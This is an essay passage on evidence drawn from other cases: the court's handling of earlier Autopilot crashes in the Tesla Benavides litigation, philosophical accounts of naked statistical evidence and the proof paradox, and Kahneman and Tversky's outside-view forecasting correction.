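The third part of the accident test is stricter than Rule 403, under which courts admit evidence unless its harm *substantially* outweighs its value. The party offering evidence of another accident must show that its value is greater than its harm. The Eleventh Circuit's reason is that such evidence has a strong potential to prejudice a jury.

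The three crashes differed from McGee's in many ways, some of them listed here as Tesla described them:

| Crash | Car | What it hit | Foot on accelerator | Hands on wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 2016 | 2015 Model S | Truck crossing the road | No | No |
| Kanagawa, Japan, 2018 | 2016 Model X | Motorcycle, stationary vehicle and pedestrians | No | No |
| Banner, early 2019 | 2018 Model 3 | Truck crossing the road | No | No |
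| McGee, April 2019 | 2019 Model S | Parked vehicle beyond a T-junction | Yes | Yes |

Tesla also pointed out that none of the other drivers had looked away briefly to pick something up. One was watching a film, one was asleep, and the third was distracted for an unknown reason. Judge Bloom thought the drivers were similar because all four had stopped paying attention while Autopilot was on, despite a system meant to prevent it. Whether a phone or a film had distracted them hardly mattered to the claim that Autopilot let drivers' minds wander.

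McGee's use of the accelerator was a more serious difference. Tesla argued that it had disabled automatic braking, which had not happened in the other cars. Judge Bloom replied that the parties disagreed about how much the pedal had switched off, and that this was a question for the jury. Even if Tesla was right, she reasoned, the difference affected only the claim about braking, not whether the car should have warned McGee, kept him attentive or let him use Autopilot on that road. She accepted that it might limit how the plaintiffs could use the other crashes.

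Tesla listed further differences in model year, hardware, software and driving conditions. Judge Bloom dismissed them because Tesla had not explained why any of them mattered. She held that the remaining differences affected the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility, so the jury could hear about the crashes and Tesla's lawyers could argue that they proved little. A difference justifies excluding an earlier crash only if it breaks the connection between that crash and the particular point the plaintiffs want to prove with it.

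When a judge rules that differences between the events affect the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility, the jurors have to decide how much each difference matters, and they may have no better idea than the judge did. To estimate the effect of a foot on the accelerator, for example, they would need to know how often Autopilot crashes happened with and without it.

### The 229 others

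The plaintiffs' larger groups were 211 frontal crashes in a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and 18 accidents that Tesla had acknowledged in written answers before the trial. The plaintiffs had not told the judge the makes and years of the cars, what they had hit, what changes Tesla had made to Autopilot, or even whether the crashes happened before McGee's. Judge Bloom excluded all 229 because she could not tell whether they were similar to McGee's.

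The trial began the next day, and within a week the judge had partly changed her mind. Her *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), dated 20 July, let the plaintiffs use the NHTSA crashes that had happened before McGee's, but only to show that Tesla had *notice* of a danger, meaning that it knew or should have known about it. She also let them read out Tesla's answers about the 18 accidents, because an admission of that kind settles a fact for the purposes of the lawsuit. They could not give more details of those accidents because they still had not shown that the accidents were similar.

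Judge Bloom had concluded, as several other courts have, that the similarity test is looser when the evidence is offered to show notice. The plaintiffs described every crash as a collision with something directly in the car's path after the driver stopped paying attention. They also pointed out that Tesla had told NHTSA in 2023 that the problem of inattentive drivers applied to every model with any version of Autopilot. That statement largely answered Tesla's argument about hardware and software.

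### Why the purpose changes the test

To prove notice, the plaintiffs had to show what Tesla could have learned before April 2019. A crash Tesla learned of in 2018 is evidence of notice even if investigators later blamed the driver, because a run of such crashes would give a careful company reason to investigate. A crash in May 2019 would not help prove notice, however similar it was, because nobody at Tesla could have known about it in April. Crashes between the sale of McGee's car and his accident could still count, because Tesla could have changed the car's software over the air at any time.

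To prove a defect, they had to show that the design caused crashes. A crash in May 2019 would be as good evidence of this as one in March, just as the later drownings were good evidence about Bessie Mundy. A crash's value as evidence depends on whether the same design feature contributed to it, so differences in the driver monitoring system, for example, would matter a great deal.

A count of crashes is also weaker evidence of a defect than of notice. Two hundred crashes are enough to alert a manufacturer, but judging whether its cars crash unusually often requires knowing how far people drove them. Inattentive drivers crash ordinary cars too, so showing that Autopilot made inattention more common or more dangerous would require comparing similar journeys with and without it. The list of 211 crashes didn't include the distance driven, which is a good reason for admitting it only as evidence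 of notice.

According to Tesla, the judge told the jurors to consider the earlier accidents only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused any of them or that any had happened in circumstances substantially similar to McGee's. If that instruction also covered the Brown, Kanagawa and Banner crashes, as Tesla's wording implies, the jury could use those crashes for fewer purposes than the 13 July order would have allowed.

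Another rule excluded some evidence regardless of its quality. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had investigated the Brown crash and published its findings on the cause. Under a federal statute, nobody can use the Board's own reports in a lawsuit for damages, although the factual reports of its individual investigators are admissible. The plaintiffs argued that the ban covered only lawsuits about the accident in the report, but Judge Bloom disagreed. The ban keeps useful evidence from juries to protect the quality of the Board's reports. Congress wanted the Board to write freely about how to prevent accidents, and companies and victims would have a reason to pressure it if its conclusions could decide lawsuits.

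### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reported that the jury had found Tesla 33% to blame. Of the total, $200 million was punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*, and the rest was compensation.

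In a motion filed that month, Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because of the evidence about other accidents. It argued that the Eleventh Circuit has never approved a looser test for notice, and that the court applied the ordinary test in *Henderson v. Ford Motor Co.* (2023) to the question of what a manufacturer knew. Tesla also objected that the judge had admitted its answers about other accidents (Tesla counts eight, while her order has 18) after finding that the plaintiffs had not shown the accidents were similar. It argued that an admission proves an accident happened but does not make it relevant.

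The second objection is strong. If an accident is informative because it is similar, Tesla's agreement that it occurred cannot make up for a lack of similarity. The first objection may matter less than it seems to. The question in *Henderson* was whether the accidents were similar enough for a jury to reasonably infer what the manufacturer knew or could foresee. That wording already ties the required similarity to the purpose of the evidence, so an ordinary test applied carefully might admit much the same evidence as a relaxed one.

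Tesla's main worry was the punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued in a court filing that Tesla knew of dozens of similar accidents from 2018 and 2019, which was enough for the jury to find gross negligence. Tesla replied that a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in the lawsuit over the Banner crash, where the family had also relied on earlier accidents. If Tesla is right that the two cases are alike, the Banner crash helped support punitive damages in Benavides's case even though the courts had ruled them out in the lawsuit over that crash.

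Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). In September 2026 the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to find that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

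The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million if the cap applies to Tesla's share. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

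### A checklist for earlier events

The rules differ between countries, and between cases about people and cases about products, but a judge deciding whether to admit evidence of an earlier event has to answer much the same questions.

1. **Purpose.** Ask the party offering the event to say what it is meant to prove and to set out each step of the reasoning. If one step is "he is the sort of person who does this", an American court will need an exception such as Rule 413, and an English court will need to go through the questions in *Hanson*.

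2. **Similarity.** Decide which features matter to that purpose before comparing the events. A long list of differences is not an objection until somebody explains how one of them weakens the inference, and a long list of similarities deserves the same scepticism.

3. **Closeness in time.** The three Tesla crashes all happened within three years of McGee's, which was close enough. But the number of years is only a guide to whether the person or product has changed. A ten-year-old failure of a valve that the manufacturer has never redesigned may be more informative than last year's failure of a part it has since replaced.

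4. **Unfair prejudice.** Consider what else the jury might do with the evidence, and whether some less inflammatory proof would serve as well, as Old Chief's admission did. If the judge admits the event for one purpose only, the jury needs to hear that limit when it hears the evidence and again before it begins to deliberate.

5. **Burden.** Establish who has to supply the missing facts. In *Benavides* it was the plaintiffs, so gaps in the record counted against them. This can be hard on an injured person when the manufacturer holds the data, and a judge who insists on detailed comparisons should also make sure that the other side has handed over what is needed to make them.

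## Whether a record of other cases can be enough for a verdict

A judge who admits a record of other cases usually expects the jury to weigh it with other evidence, such as a witness or a fingerprint, but occasionally there is none. Lawyers call a base rate *naked statistical evidence* when a party offers it without any evidence specific to the case. Courts often reject such proof even when the base rate is well above the standard of proof, although they would accept an eyewitness who was no more likely to be right. Philosophers call this the *proof paradox*.

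### From a bus in Winthrop to the blue bus

The standard example comes from a real lawsuit. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a woman named Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She swerved and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on Main Street, and its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute run along that street.

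In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Spalding (1945) held for the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court that a jury could not find the company liable on this evidence, because the bus might have been a private or chartered one. The "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured Smith somewhat, but proof required the tribunal to actually believe her claim. He quoted an earlier judgment that a court can't find that an undescribed car made this year is coloured and not black just because most of this year's cars are coloured.

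Nobody gave the court a percentage, so later writers made one up. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, describe two accidents. In the first, an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the second, nobody could identify the bus, but the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Most people would accept the witness and balk at the ownership figure, though a court relying on either would be wrong 30% of the time. (Strictly, the two match only if the first accident happened where the companies own equal numbers of buses. Otherwise the witness adds to a base rate, as in the cab problem.)

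In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the gatecrasher example, a hypothetical rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. No tickets had been issued. The chance that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1%, which is just enough to meet the civil standard of proof. The organisers could therefore win against any spectator they sued, and by the same reasoning against all 1,000.

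The prison yard example raises the same problem in criminal law. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one refused to join in. There is a 99% probability that Jones, one of the prisoners, took part, but few people would convict him.

### Mrs Prob's dog

The psychologist Gary Wells tested these reactions in experiments published in 1992. His participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by Mrs Prob, a colour-blind woman whose dog had been killed by a bus. One group read that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road and the Grey Bus Company for the rest. Another group read that an attendant at a weigh station had logged a blue bus at about the right time, and that his log was wrong 20% of the time. Both groups put the chance that a blue bus had killed the dog at about 80% on average. But only 8.2% of the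 first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

In another pair of cases, an official compared tyre tracks from the scene with the two companies' buses. One group read that the tracks matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones. The other read that the official's matching technique was right 80% of the time and that he believed a blue bus was responsible. Both groups again estimated about an 80% chance that a blue bus was responsible, but only the second tended to find against the blue bus company.

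The result with the tracks is surprising because the tracks are evidence about this particular case. The bus that killed the dog left them, and they were four times as likely to come from a blue bus as from a grey one. The jurors' reluctance therefore can't simply be a dislike of base rates.

Wells suggested that jurors want evidence that they would have to disbelieve if they decided the other way. Someone who concludes that a grey bus did it must think the official's belief was mistaken, but can still accept that the tracks match 80% of the blue buses. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, tested this and other explanations. It made no difference whether a human witness or a computer program concluded that the bus was blue, so participants were not just deferring to another person. The most successful explanation was that people are less willing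 to find a company liable when they can easily imagine the other company's bus doing it, but this accounted for only part of the gap.

The effect is not always so large. In *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, an undergraduate thesis, Tripp (2010) found that 44% of the participants who read about the attendant held the company liable, compared with 24% of those who read about the tracks. Some of these participants read versions in which the chance of a blue bus was only 40%. Tripp also excluded 38 of her 152 participants because they could not explain "preponderance of the evidence" immediately after reading a definition, so some jurors in experiments like these may be applying the wrong standard.

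Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, report four experiments in which people were reluctant to impose liability based on any kind of indirect evidence, even when the experiments controlled for the usual explanations. They call this an anti-inference bias. If they are right, people's reluctance in the blue bus case is one instance of a much wider reluctance, and a theory that justifies only the refusal to rely on statistics may be explaining the wrong thing.

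### Accepting the verdict

Legal probabilists hold that a standard of proof is a level of probability, and that any evidence that reaches that level is enough. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in the Florida State University Law Review, applies this view to criminal convictions as well as civil rulings. The argument for it is that it makes verdicts more accurate. Suppose 100 people sue the Blue Bus Company over accidents involving unidentified buses, and the company was responsible for 80 of the accidents. If courts find for all 100 people, 20 verdicts will be wrong, but if they find against all of them, 80 will be.

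On this view, the reluctance arises because the numbers make the risk of error so plain. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, compares a prisoner who has a 4% chance of being innocent with a defendant whom an eyewitness identifies. The eyewitness may be just as likely to be wrong, but nobody can calculate that chance, so it is easier to ignore. Shaviro doubts that this difference matters much morally, and he treats *Smith* as a mistake. Callen, in *Adjudication and the Appearance of Statistical Evidence*, replies that Shaviro's criticism rests on flawed assumptions about proof. The court in *Smith* required actual belief, and a person can bet on blue at good odds without believing that this particular bus was blue.

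Other probabilists, including the philosophers Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, attribute much of the reluctance to weak or missing evidence. A real claimant could ask for the company's logs, question its drivers and look for a dented bumper. If she offers only the company's market share, a juror may wonder what else she found. Suppose that 90% of people hit by a blue bus would find further evidence against the company, and that 10% of people hit by a red one would. The absence of such evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 10/90, which lowers the probability that a blue bus hit her from 80% to 31%. If only half of those hit by a blue bus would find further evidence, the probability falls only to 69%, and the claimant should still win.

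This explanation fits *Smith*, where somebody could have asked the driver of the 12:45 bus. It fits the prison yard less well, because the story rules out any further evidence and people still refuse to convict. Probabilists can say that readers don't fully believe the story, because in a real prison there would be bruises, cameras and informers. That may be true, but it only explains away the intuition and doesn't give the innocent prisoner a reason to accept his conviction.

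### Causes and counterfactuals

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that proof needs the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness who says that the bus was blue normally says so because a blue bus went past. The Blue Bus Company's market share has no such connection to the accident, since it was the same beforehand. Without that connection, Thomson thought, a correct verdict would be a matter of luck, as when someone concludes, without checking the result, that a lottery ticket has lost.

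Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, repeats an objection to Thomson's view that several philosophers have made. If Jones took part in the attack, his guilt helped to cause the evidence, because the evidence would have shown 98 attackers instead of 99 if he had stayed out. Thomson's defenders could answer that his guilt explains the total but not why the evidence points to *him*, since it points equally to the prisoner who refused.

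David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher developed a similar idea in 2012 without relying on causes. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper has a sensitive belief that her ticket lost, because if it had won, the paper would almost certainly have printed her number. Someone who relies on the odds alone would believe her ticket had lost even if it had won. The chance of error can be equally small in both cases, yet many people say that only the newspaper reader *knows* that her ticket lost. A court's belief based on market share alone is not sensitive, because the share would be the same if a red bus had hit the claimant.

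Sensitivity does not explain all of Wells's results. If a grey bus had killed the dog, it would most probably have left tracks that didn't match most of the blue buses. The track evidence was therefore sensitive, but participants still would not rely on it.

Enoch and his co-authors object to insensitive evidence on practical grounds, because it weakens the incentive to obey the law. If a court will convict everyone who was in the yard, a prisoner who sees the attack begin has no legal reason to stay out of it. They do not claim that courts need knowledge, and they call it "knowledge fetishism" to prefer less accurate verdicts because those verdicts count as knowledge.

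The argument also applies to buses, though unexpectedly it applies to the company that causes fewer accidents. Suppose there are 100 accidents and Blue causes 70 of them. If courts rely on market share, Blue pays for all 100, and Red pays nothing for its 30. Blue still has a good reason to drive carefully, because it saves the damages for each accident it prevents, but Red has no such reason because it pays nothing either way. If courts instead believe witnesses who are 70% accurate, Blue pays for 58 accidents and Red for 42. Both methods produce 30 wrong verdicts, but with witnesses both companies can reduce what they pay by causing fewer accidents.

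Chiao doubts that the effect on incentives would often be decisive. Many people know little about how courts treat evidence, and many obey the law for moral or social reasons whatever the penalty. His doubts are more convincing about violent crime than about bus companies, which have lawyers and go to court repeatedly. The incentive argument may therefore be strongest in civil disputes between businesses, but the intuition it is meant to support is strongest in criminal trials.

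### Accuracy over many cases

Chiao also questions whether evidence has to track the truth in each case. He would judge a method as doctors judge a test, by how many guilty people it identifies and how many innocent people it clears over a long run of cases. He calls this *diagnosticity*. Diagnosticity comes in degrees, unlike sensitivity, which a belief either has or lacks.

Among the hundred prisoners, the rule "everyone in the yard is guilty" identifies all 99 attackers and clears nobody. If the investigators had started by suspecting a whole town, with 9,900 people outside the yard, the same rule would have cleared 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. Chiao gives this success rate as 0.99, but his figures give 99.99%.

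Chiao accepts that a method gets no credit for clearing people whom nobody suspected. So the town example doesn't help defend the evidence in the original story, where everyone already knows that the attackers were in the yard. That leaves a comparison of errors. Convicting all 100 prisoners produces one wrongful conviction, and acquitting them produces 99 wrongful acquittals (Chiao says 100, but one prisoner is innocent). If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting everyone does less harm, by 9 to 99. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to think either that a wrongful conviction is at least 99 times as bad or that courts shouldn't add up errors like this.

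Chiao applies this argument to computer programs that decide legal cases. Critics often object that such programs are biased or opaque, but better engineering could in principle fix those faults. He thinks a deeper unease would remain, because proving a claim about most people who resemble a defendant seems very different from proving it about the defendant himself. The objection to naked statistical evidence has the same source. If that objection doesn't cancel the value of accurate verdicts in the prison yard case, it doesn't rule out a fair and accurate program either.

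Chiao then considers the objection that the rule of law requires courts to check that the state is acting lawfully in each case, and that "we are usually entitled to punish people like this" is not such a check. He replies that courts must also treat like cases alike, which they do by comparing cases on a limited number of features and ignoring the rest, as the judges in *Shonubi* had to. He adds that institutions other than courts might be able to protect people from arbitrary power, and gives the example of a speed camera reliable enough to issue tickets automatically.

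The speed camera is a poor test of his argument, however, because it measures the speed of this driver's car, which makes it case-specific evidence with a known error rate, like a good eyewitness's testimony. The equivalent of the prison yard would be a program that fined everyone on a road where 99% of drivers speed. Few people would accept that, and drivers would have no reason to slow down. Programs that predict an outcome from the records of similar people are closer to this program than to the camera. Chiao gives good reasons not to reject them automatically, but their accuracy alone does not settle whether a court may use them to establish what someone did.

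### Errors that need explaining

Martin Smith, a philosopher of knowledge, thinks a verdict needs evidence that gives *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim this support if the claim's being false would require more explanation than its being true. If a witness says that a bus was blue and it was red, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If the evidence is only that 90% of the buses are blue and this one was red, no explanation is needed, because one bus in ten is red. A post on the Oxford University Press blog says of this second case that "you took a gamble and you lost". The percentage therefore doesn't give normic support to the claim that the bus was blue.

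An error can need explaining and still be common. A witness who saw a stranger for two seconds on a dark street may well be wrong, and if she is, there will be a reason. Her testimony therefore gives normic support to a claim that may be quite improbable. Smith's supporters can reply that a verdict needs both normic support and a high probability. That reply seems right, but it means that normic support cannot replace the probability threshold, and that courts will sometimes have to reject the more accurate of two kinds of evidence.

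Sarah Moss and Georgi Gardiner take a related approach, under which proof must rule out the *relevant alternatives*. A court that hears a good witness need not rule out that the defendant has an unknown identical twin. But in the prison yard case, an obvious alternative is that Jones is the one man who refused, and the evidence does nothing to rule this out. The account matches how defence lawyers argue, since they try to make some innocent explanation seem too serious to ignore.

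It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant. If relevance depends on probability, a 1% alternative should count equally whether the doubt comes from a crowd or from a witness's eyesight, and the account becomes probabilism again. If it depends on something else, the account's defenders have to say what. Moss thinks jurors have a moral duty to a person to remember that he may be an exception to a generalisation, even an accurate one. Chiao objects that it is unclear whether the blue-bus statistic concerns a person (the driver) or a thing (the bus), and that views like this often assume that defendants have a right to acquittal unless the court knows they are guilty.

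Gardiner adds that when a court convicts an innocent person, the mistake should come from something abnormal and not be a routine result of the court's own method. Chiao finds this hard to understand, because a man wrongly imprisoned for years is no better off if the cause was a mistaken witness. He is right about the harm, but Gardiner could reply that her complaint is about the procedure, since two people can suffer the same harm when only one of them has had a fair procedure.

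### Autonomy and the wholesale verdict

Other writers object to inferring a person's conduct from the conduct of others. David Wasserman argued in the early 1990s that this denies the defendant's autonomy, meaning his capacity to act differently from the people around him. Amit Pundik has developed the argument by examining what a fact-finder must assume about human behaviour to draw the inference. In the prison yard, the case against Jones assumes that he did what the crowd did, while testimony from a witness who saw him hit the guard doesn't depend on that assumption.

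Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, agrees that autonomy is at stake but thinks the decision to require specific evidence is political, and that no statistical argument could prove it right or wrong. He objects to what he calls a wholesale approach. If 96% of a company's female employees have suffered discrimination and the standard of proof is 95%, every woman who sues will win, including the 4% who suffered none. If the figure is 94%, every woman who sues will lose. The fact-finder settles every case by comparing two percentages, without deciding anything about a particular woman.

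The autonomy argument does not explain the blue bus case well. A company's market share is not a prediction about anyone's choices, yet Wells's participants still objected to relying on it. The argument's defenders can limit it to criminal cases, but even there it may exclude too much. A jury that hears that a husband had insured his wife's life reasons from how people in general respond to money, and nobody thinks this insults him. Wasserman and Pundik could say that motive is usually only part of the evidence, but then they would need to explain why an inference that denies a man's autonomy becomes acceptable when there is other evidence.

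Kotsoglou can avoid this problem because a legal system may adopt a rule for the values it expresses without claiming that every inference the rule bans is unsound. But the people who lose under the rule have claims too. If 94 or 96 of every 100 women have suffered discrimination and none can prove she is one of them, a rule that protects the employer's individuality gives them nothing.

### A DNA match and nothing else

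The dispute matters in practice because of DNA evidence. In what lawyers call a *cold hit*, police find a trace that could only have come from the attacker, search a database and match it to a man nobody had suspected. Suppose the database holds five million men, only one of whom matches, and another 15 million men outside it could have committed the crime. Suppose too that all 20 million were equally likely to be guilty before the search.

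If the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion, the expected number of matching men among the 15 million is 0.015, and the probability that the man in the database left the trace is 1/1.015, or 98.5%. With an older or damaged sample, the chance of a coincidental match might be one in ten million, which raises the expected number to 1.5 and lowers the probability to 1/2.5, or 40%. Both calculations leave out contamination and mixed-up samples, which may be the larger risk in practice.

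The accounts give different answers in the one-in-a-billion case, assuming that the police found no other evidence for or against him:

| Account | Prison yard (99%) | DNA match alone (98.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold of 95% | Convict | Convict |
| Causal connection | Acquit | Convict |
| Sensitivity and incentives | Acquit | Convict |
| Normic support | Acquit | Acquit |
| Relevant alternatives | Acquit | Convict if a coincidental match is too remote to take seriously |
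| Autonomy | Acquit | Convict for Wasserman and Pundik, but probably acquit for Kotsoglou |

Thomson's account allows the conviction because, if the man is guilty, he left the DNA that produced the match. The match is also sensitive, since a trace from someone else would almost certainly not have matched him. It does not weaken incentives either, because a man who attacks no one has almost no chance of matching an attacker's trace.

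However, both of these accounts give the same answer even when the probability is only 40%. The match still has the right causal history if he is guilty, and a stranger's trace would still almost certainly not have matched him. So neither account can be a complete theory of proof, because each also needs a probability threshold.

Normic support is the strictest standard. Two people can share the tested parts of their DNA by coincidence, and the coincidence needs no further explanation. This holds even at odds of one in a billion, because Smith's test does not depend on how improbable an event is. Someone who wins a lottery at those odds has simply been lucky. Followers of Smith must therefore either acquit or find some reason why DNA is different.

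Wasserman's autonomy objection does not apply to DNA evidence, because the frequency of a DNA profile is a fact about other people's genes and implies nothing about how they behave. But Kotsoglou treats DNA as the leading example of statistical evidence and asks whether it can ever identify an individual by itself.

Courts have not been consistent either. Kotsoglou reports that the English Court of Appeal once held that DNA alone could not support a conviction, but has since said that no legal principle stops a jury from considering such a case. The English cases he mentions involved DNA on a grenade's firing pin, a scarf and a balaclava. DNA on objects like these may well be the defendant's but have got there innocently. The match probability doesn't address that possibility, because it concerns only coincidental matches.

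### Where courts already accept class evidence

Some courts have used evidence about a whole class of cases to decide who pays damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a suit over DES, a synthetic hormone that pregnant women had taken to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, often to the same formula, and few of the daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court held that a daughter who sued the makers of a substantial share of the market could recover damages from each in proportion to its share, except from any company that proved it could not have made the pills her mother took.

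Under *market-share liability*, a company pays each victim a share of her damages equal to its share of the market. Suppose 1,000 women each suffered harm worth $100,000, and a company had 20% of the market. It pays each woman $20,000, or $20 million altogether, which equals the harm to the 200 women it probably injured. An all-or-nothing rule would do much worse. A company with 60% of the market would pay for all the harm, and if no company had more than half, nobody would pay.

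The same idea deals with part of Cohen's puzzle. If a ticket cost $10, suing every spectator for the full price would bring in $10,000, when the organisers had lost only $5,010. Charging everyone 50.1% of the price would recover exactly the loss, but the 499 people who had paid for tickets would each be charged another $5.01. The DES makers had a weaker complaint than those 499 people, because all of the makers had sold the drug that the women said was dangerous, whereas in the blue bus case only one company's driver did anything wrong.

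Other decisions seem closer to simply accepting a base rate. Enoch and Fisher cite *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, in which a Michigan appeals court presumed that Hertz owned a yellow truck with its logo because it owned 90% of such trucks. The American judge Richard Posner pointed out that the logo was evidence about the truck itself. In *Kramer v. Weedhopper*, a bolt failed on an aircraft that a man had built from a kit, and an Illinois court let him pursue the company that supplied 90% of the kit maker's bolts. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), a criminal case, the Supreme Court allowed the inference that heroin had been smuggled because more than 98% of the heroin in the country was smuggled. Courts that treat a relative risk above 2 as proof that a chemical caused an illness also rely on a group figure.

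Jonathan Koehler, a scholar of law and psychology, found that judges in American appeals were more likely to consider a base rate relevant when the case seemed to have a statistical structure, when a party claimed that something had happened by chance, when the reference class shared particular features with the case, or when no individual evidence was available. Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, go further and use their title to call the law's supposed aversion a mistake.

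Demanding individual evidence doesn't always protect the weaker party. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on statistics, like the plaintiff in the 'blue bus' case. He presented a study showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of black victims. The Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four because, even if the study was sound, it did not show that any official had discriminated against *him*.

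### Knowledge and what a person is owed

The objections from Thomson's causal connection, sensitivity and normic support are all about knowledge. They explain why somebody who relies on a base rate does not seem to know that the bus was blue, and they would apply equally to a lottery ticket. But courts have to decide cases without knowledge all the time. If one method gives less knowledge than another but convicts fewer innocent people and frees fewer guilty ones, it is hard to see why anyone outside philosophy should prefer the other. Enoch and his co-authors concede this, so they base their case on incentives.

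Moss, Gardiner, Wasserman, Pundik and Kotsoglou are concerned at least partly with what a court owes the person in front of it. Their objections are part of the wider moral complaint about judging people by the groups they belong to. These objections are strongest when the state punishes someone and much weaker when two companies dispute a bill. Lewis Ross, a philosopher who works on the proof paradox, likewise thinks that the criminal standard of proof has a different justification from the civil one and must be interpreted more strictly.

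Comparing the risks to an innocent person supports treating the two kinds of trial differently. The chance that the person convicted is innocent is about the same in both, 1% in the prison yard case and 1.5% in the DNA case. But if the court convicts everyone who was in the yard, the prisoner who refused to join the attack is certain to be convicted, and nothing he did could have prevented it. An innocent man on the database has about a one in a billion chance of matching the trace. A criminal court plausibly owes people a real chance to avoid punishment by obeying the law, which they have when it convicts on a DNA match but not when it convicts everyone in the yard.

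On that view, a prosecutor should need both a high probability of guilt and at least one piece of evidence that would probably have been different if the defendant were innocent. A civil court has less reason to require such evidence, because somebody has to bear the loss whatever it decides. If the court has only a base rate and cannot expect better evidence, dividing the loss in proportion, as in *Sindell*, will often be fairer than leaving all of it with the injured person.

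## Forecasting a project from the outcomes of similar projects

Courts worry about relying too much on other cases, but planners tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore them.

### The curriculum team

Daniel Kahneman, one of the two psychologists behind the cab problem, once joined a group of teachers and academics who were writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked each of them to write down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how other teams had done from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken between seven and ten years, and he thought the present team was slightly below average. The group carried on and took eight years, and according to *The outside view*, a textbook chapter that retells the story, nobody used the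 result.

A few minutes earlier, the expert had guessed about two years, like everyone else, even though he already knew the facts he would use to answer Kahneman's question. His first guess was an *inside view*, a forecast from the details of the present case. His answer to Kahneman was an *outside view*, a forecast from the outcomes of similar cases.

The story is weak evidence that outside views are accurate. It concerns one project, one of the method's inventors tells it, and the reference class was whatever teams one man could remember. But we have reason to expect inside views to be too hopeful, because many separate problems can each delay a project. Builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. If twenty such problems each have an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64%. Planners who know this often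 add a margin for delays, but they usually stay too close to their original figure. The outcomes of earlier projects reflect such problems, including ones that no planner would have thought to list.

### Kahneman and Tversky's corrective procedure

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed five steps for combining what forecasters know about a case with the outcomes of similar cases. They illustrated the steps with a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales. They published the report more widely in 1979.

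1. Choose a reference class, such as recent books of the same type.
2. Find the average outcome in the class and how widely the outcomes vary. Suppose these books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The editor loves the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Estimate how predictable the outcome is. The measure is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, written ρ, which is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. An editor with no record of past predictions can instead estimate how often he would correctly say which of two manuscripts will sell more. If that share is *p*, then 2*p* − 1 is a rough substitute for ρ. An editor who would be right 80% of the time gets 0.6.
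5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

For this book, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions had no relation to sales, he should predict 4,000 for every book.

The substitute in step 4 is very rough. If predictions and sales both followed a bell curve, an editor who ranked 80% of pairs correctly would have a correlation of about 0.81, and the estimate would be nearly 10,500.

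It's also easy to apply the formula backwards. In a 2003 Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, an executive expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and the correlation is 0.6. They calculate a corrected figure of $62 million, but the 1977 rule gives $73 million. Their calculation moves the estimate 60% of the way to the average, when it should move it 40%. Under their method, even an executive whose predictions were always perfect would have to predict the average instead.

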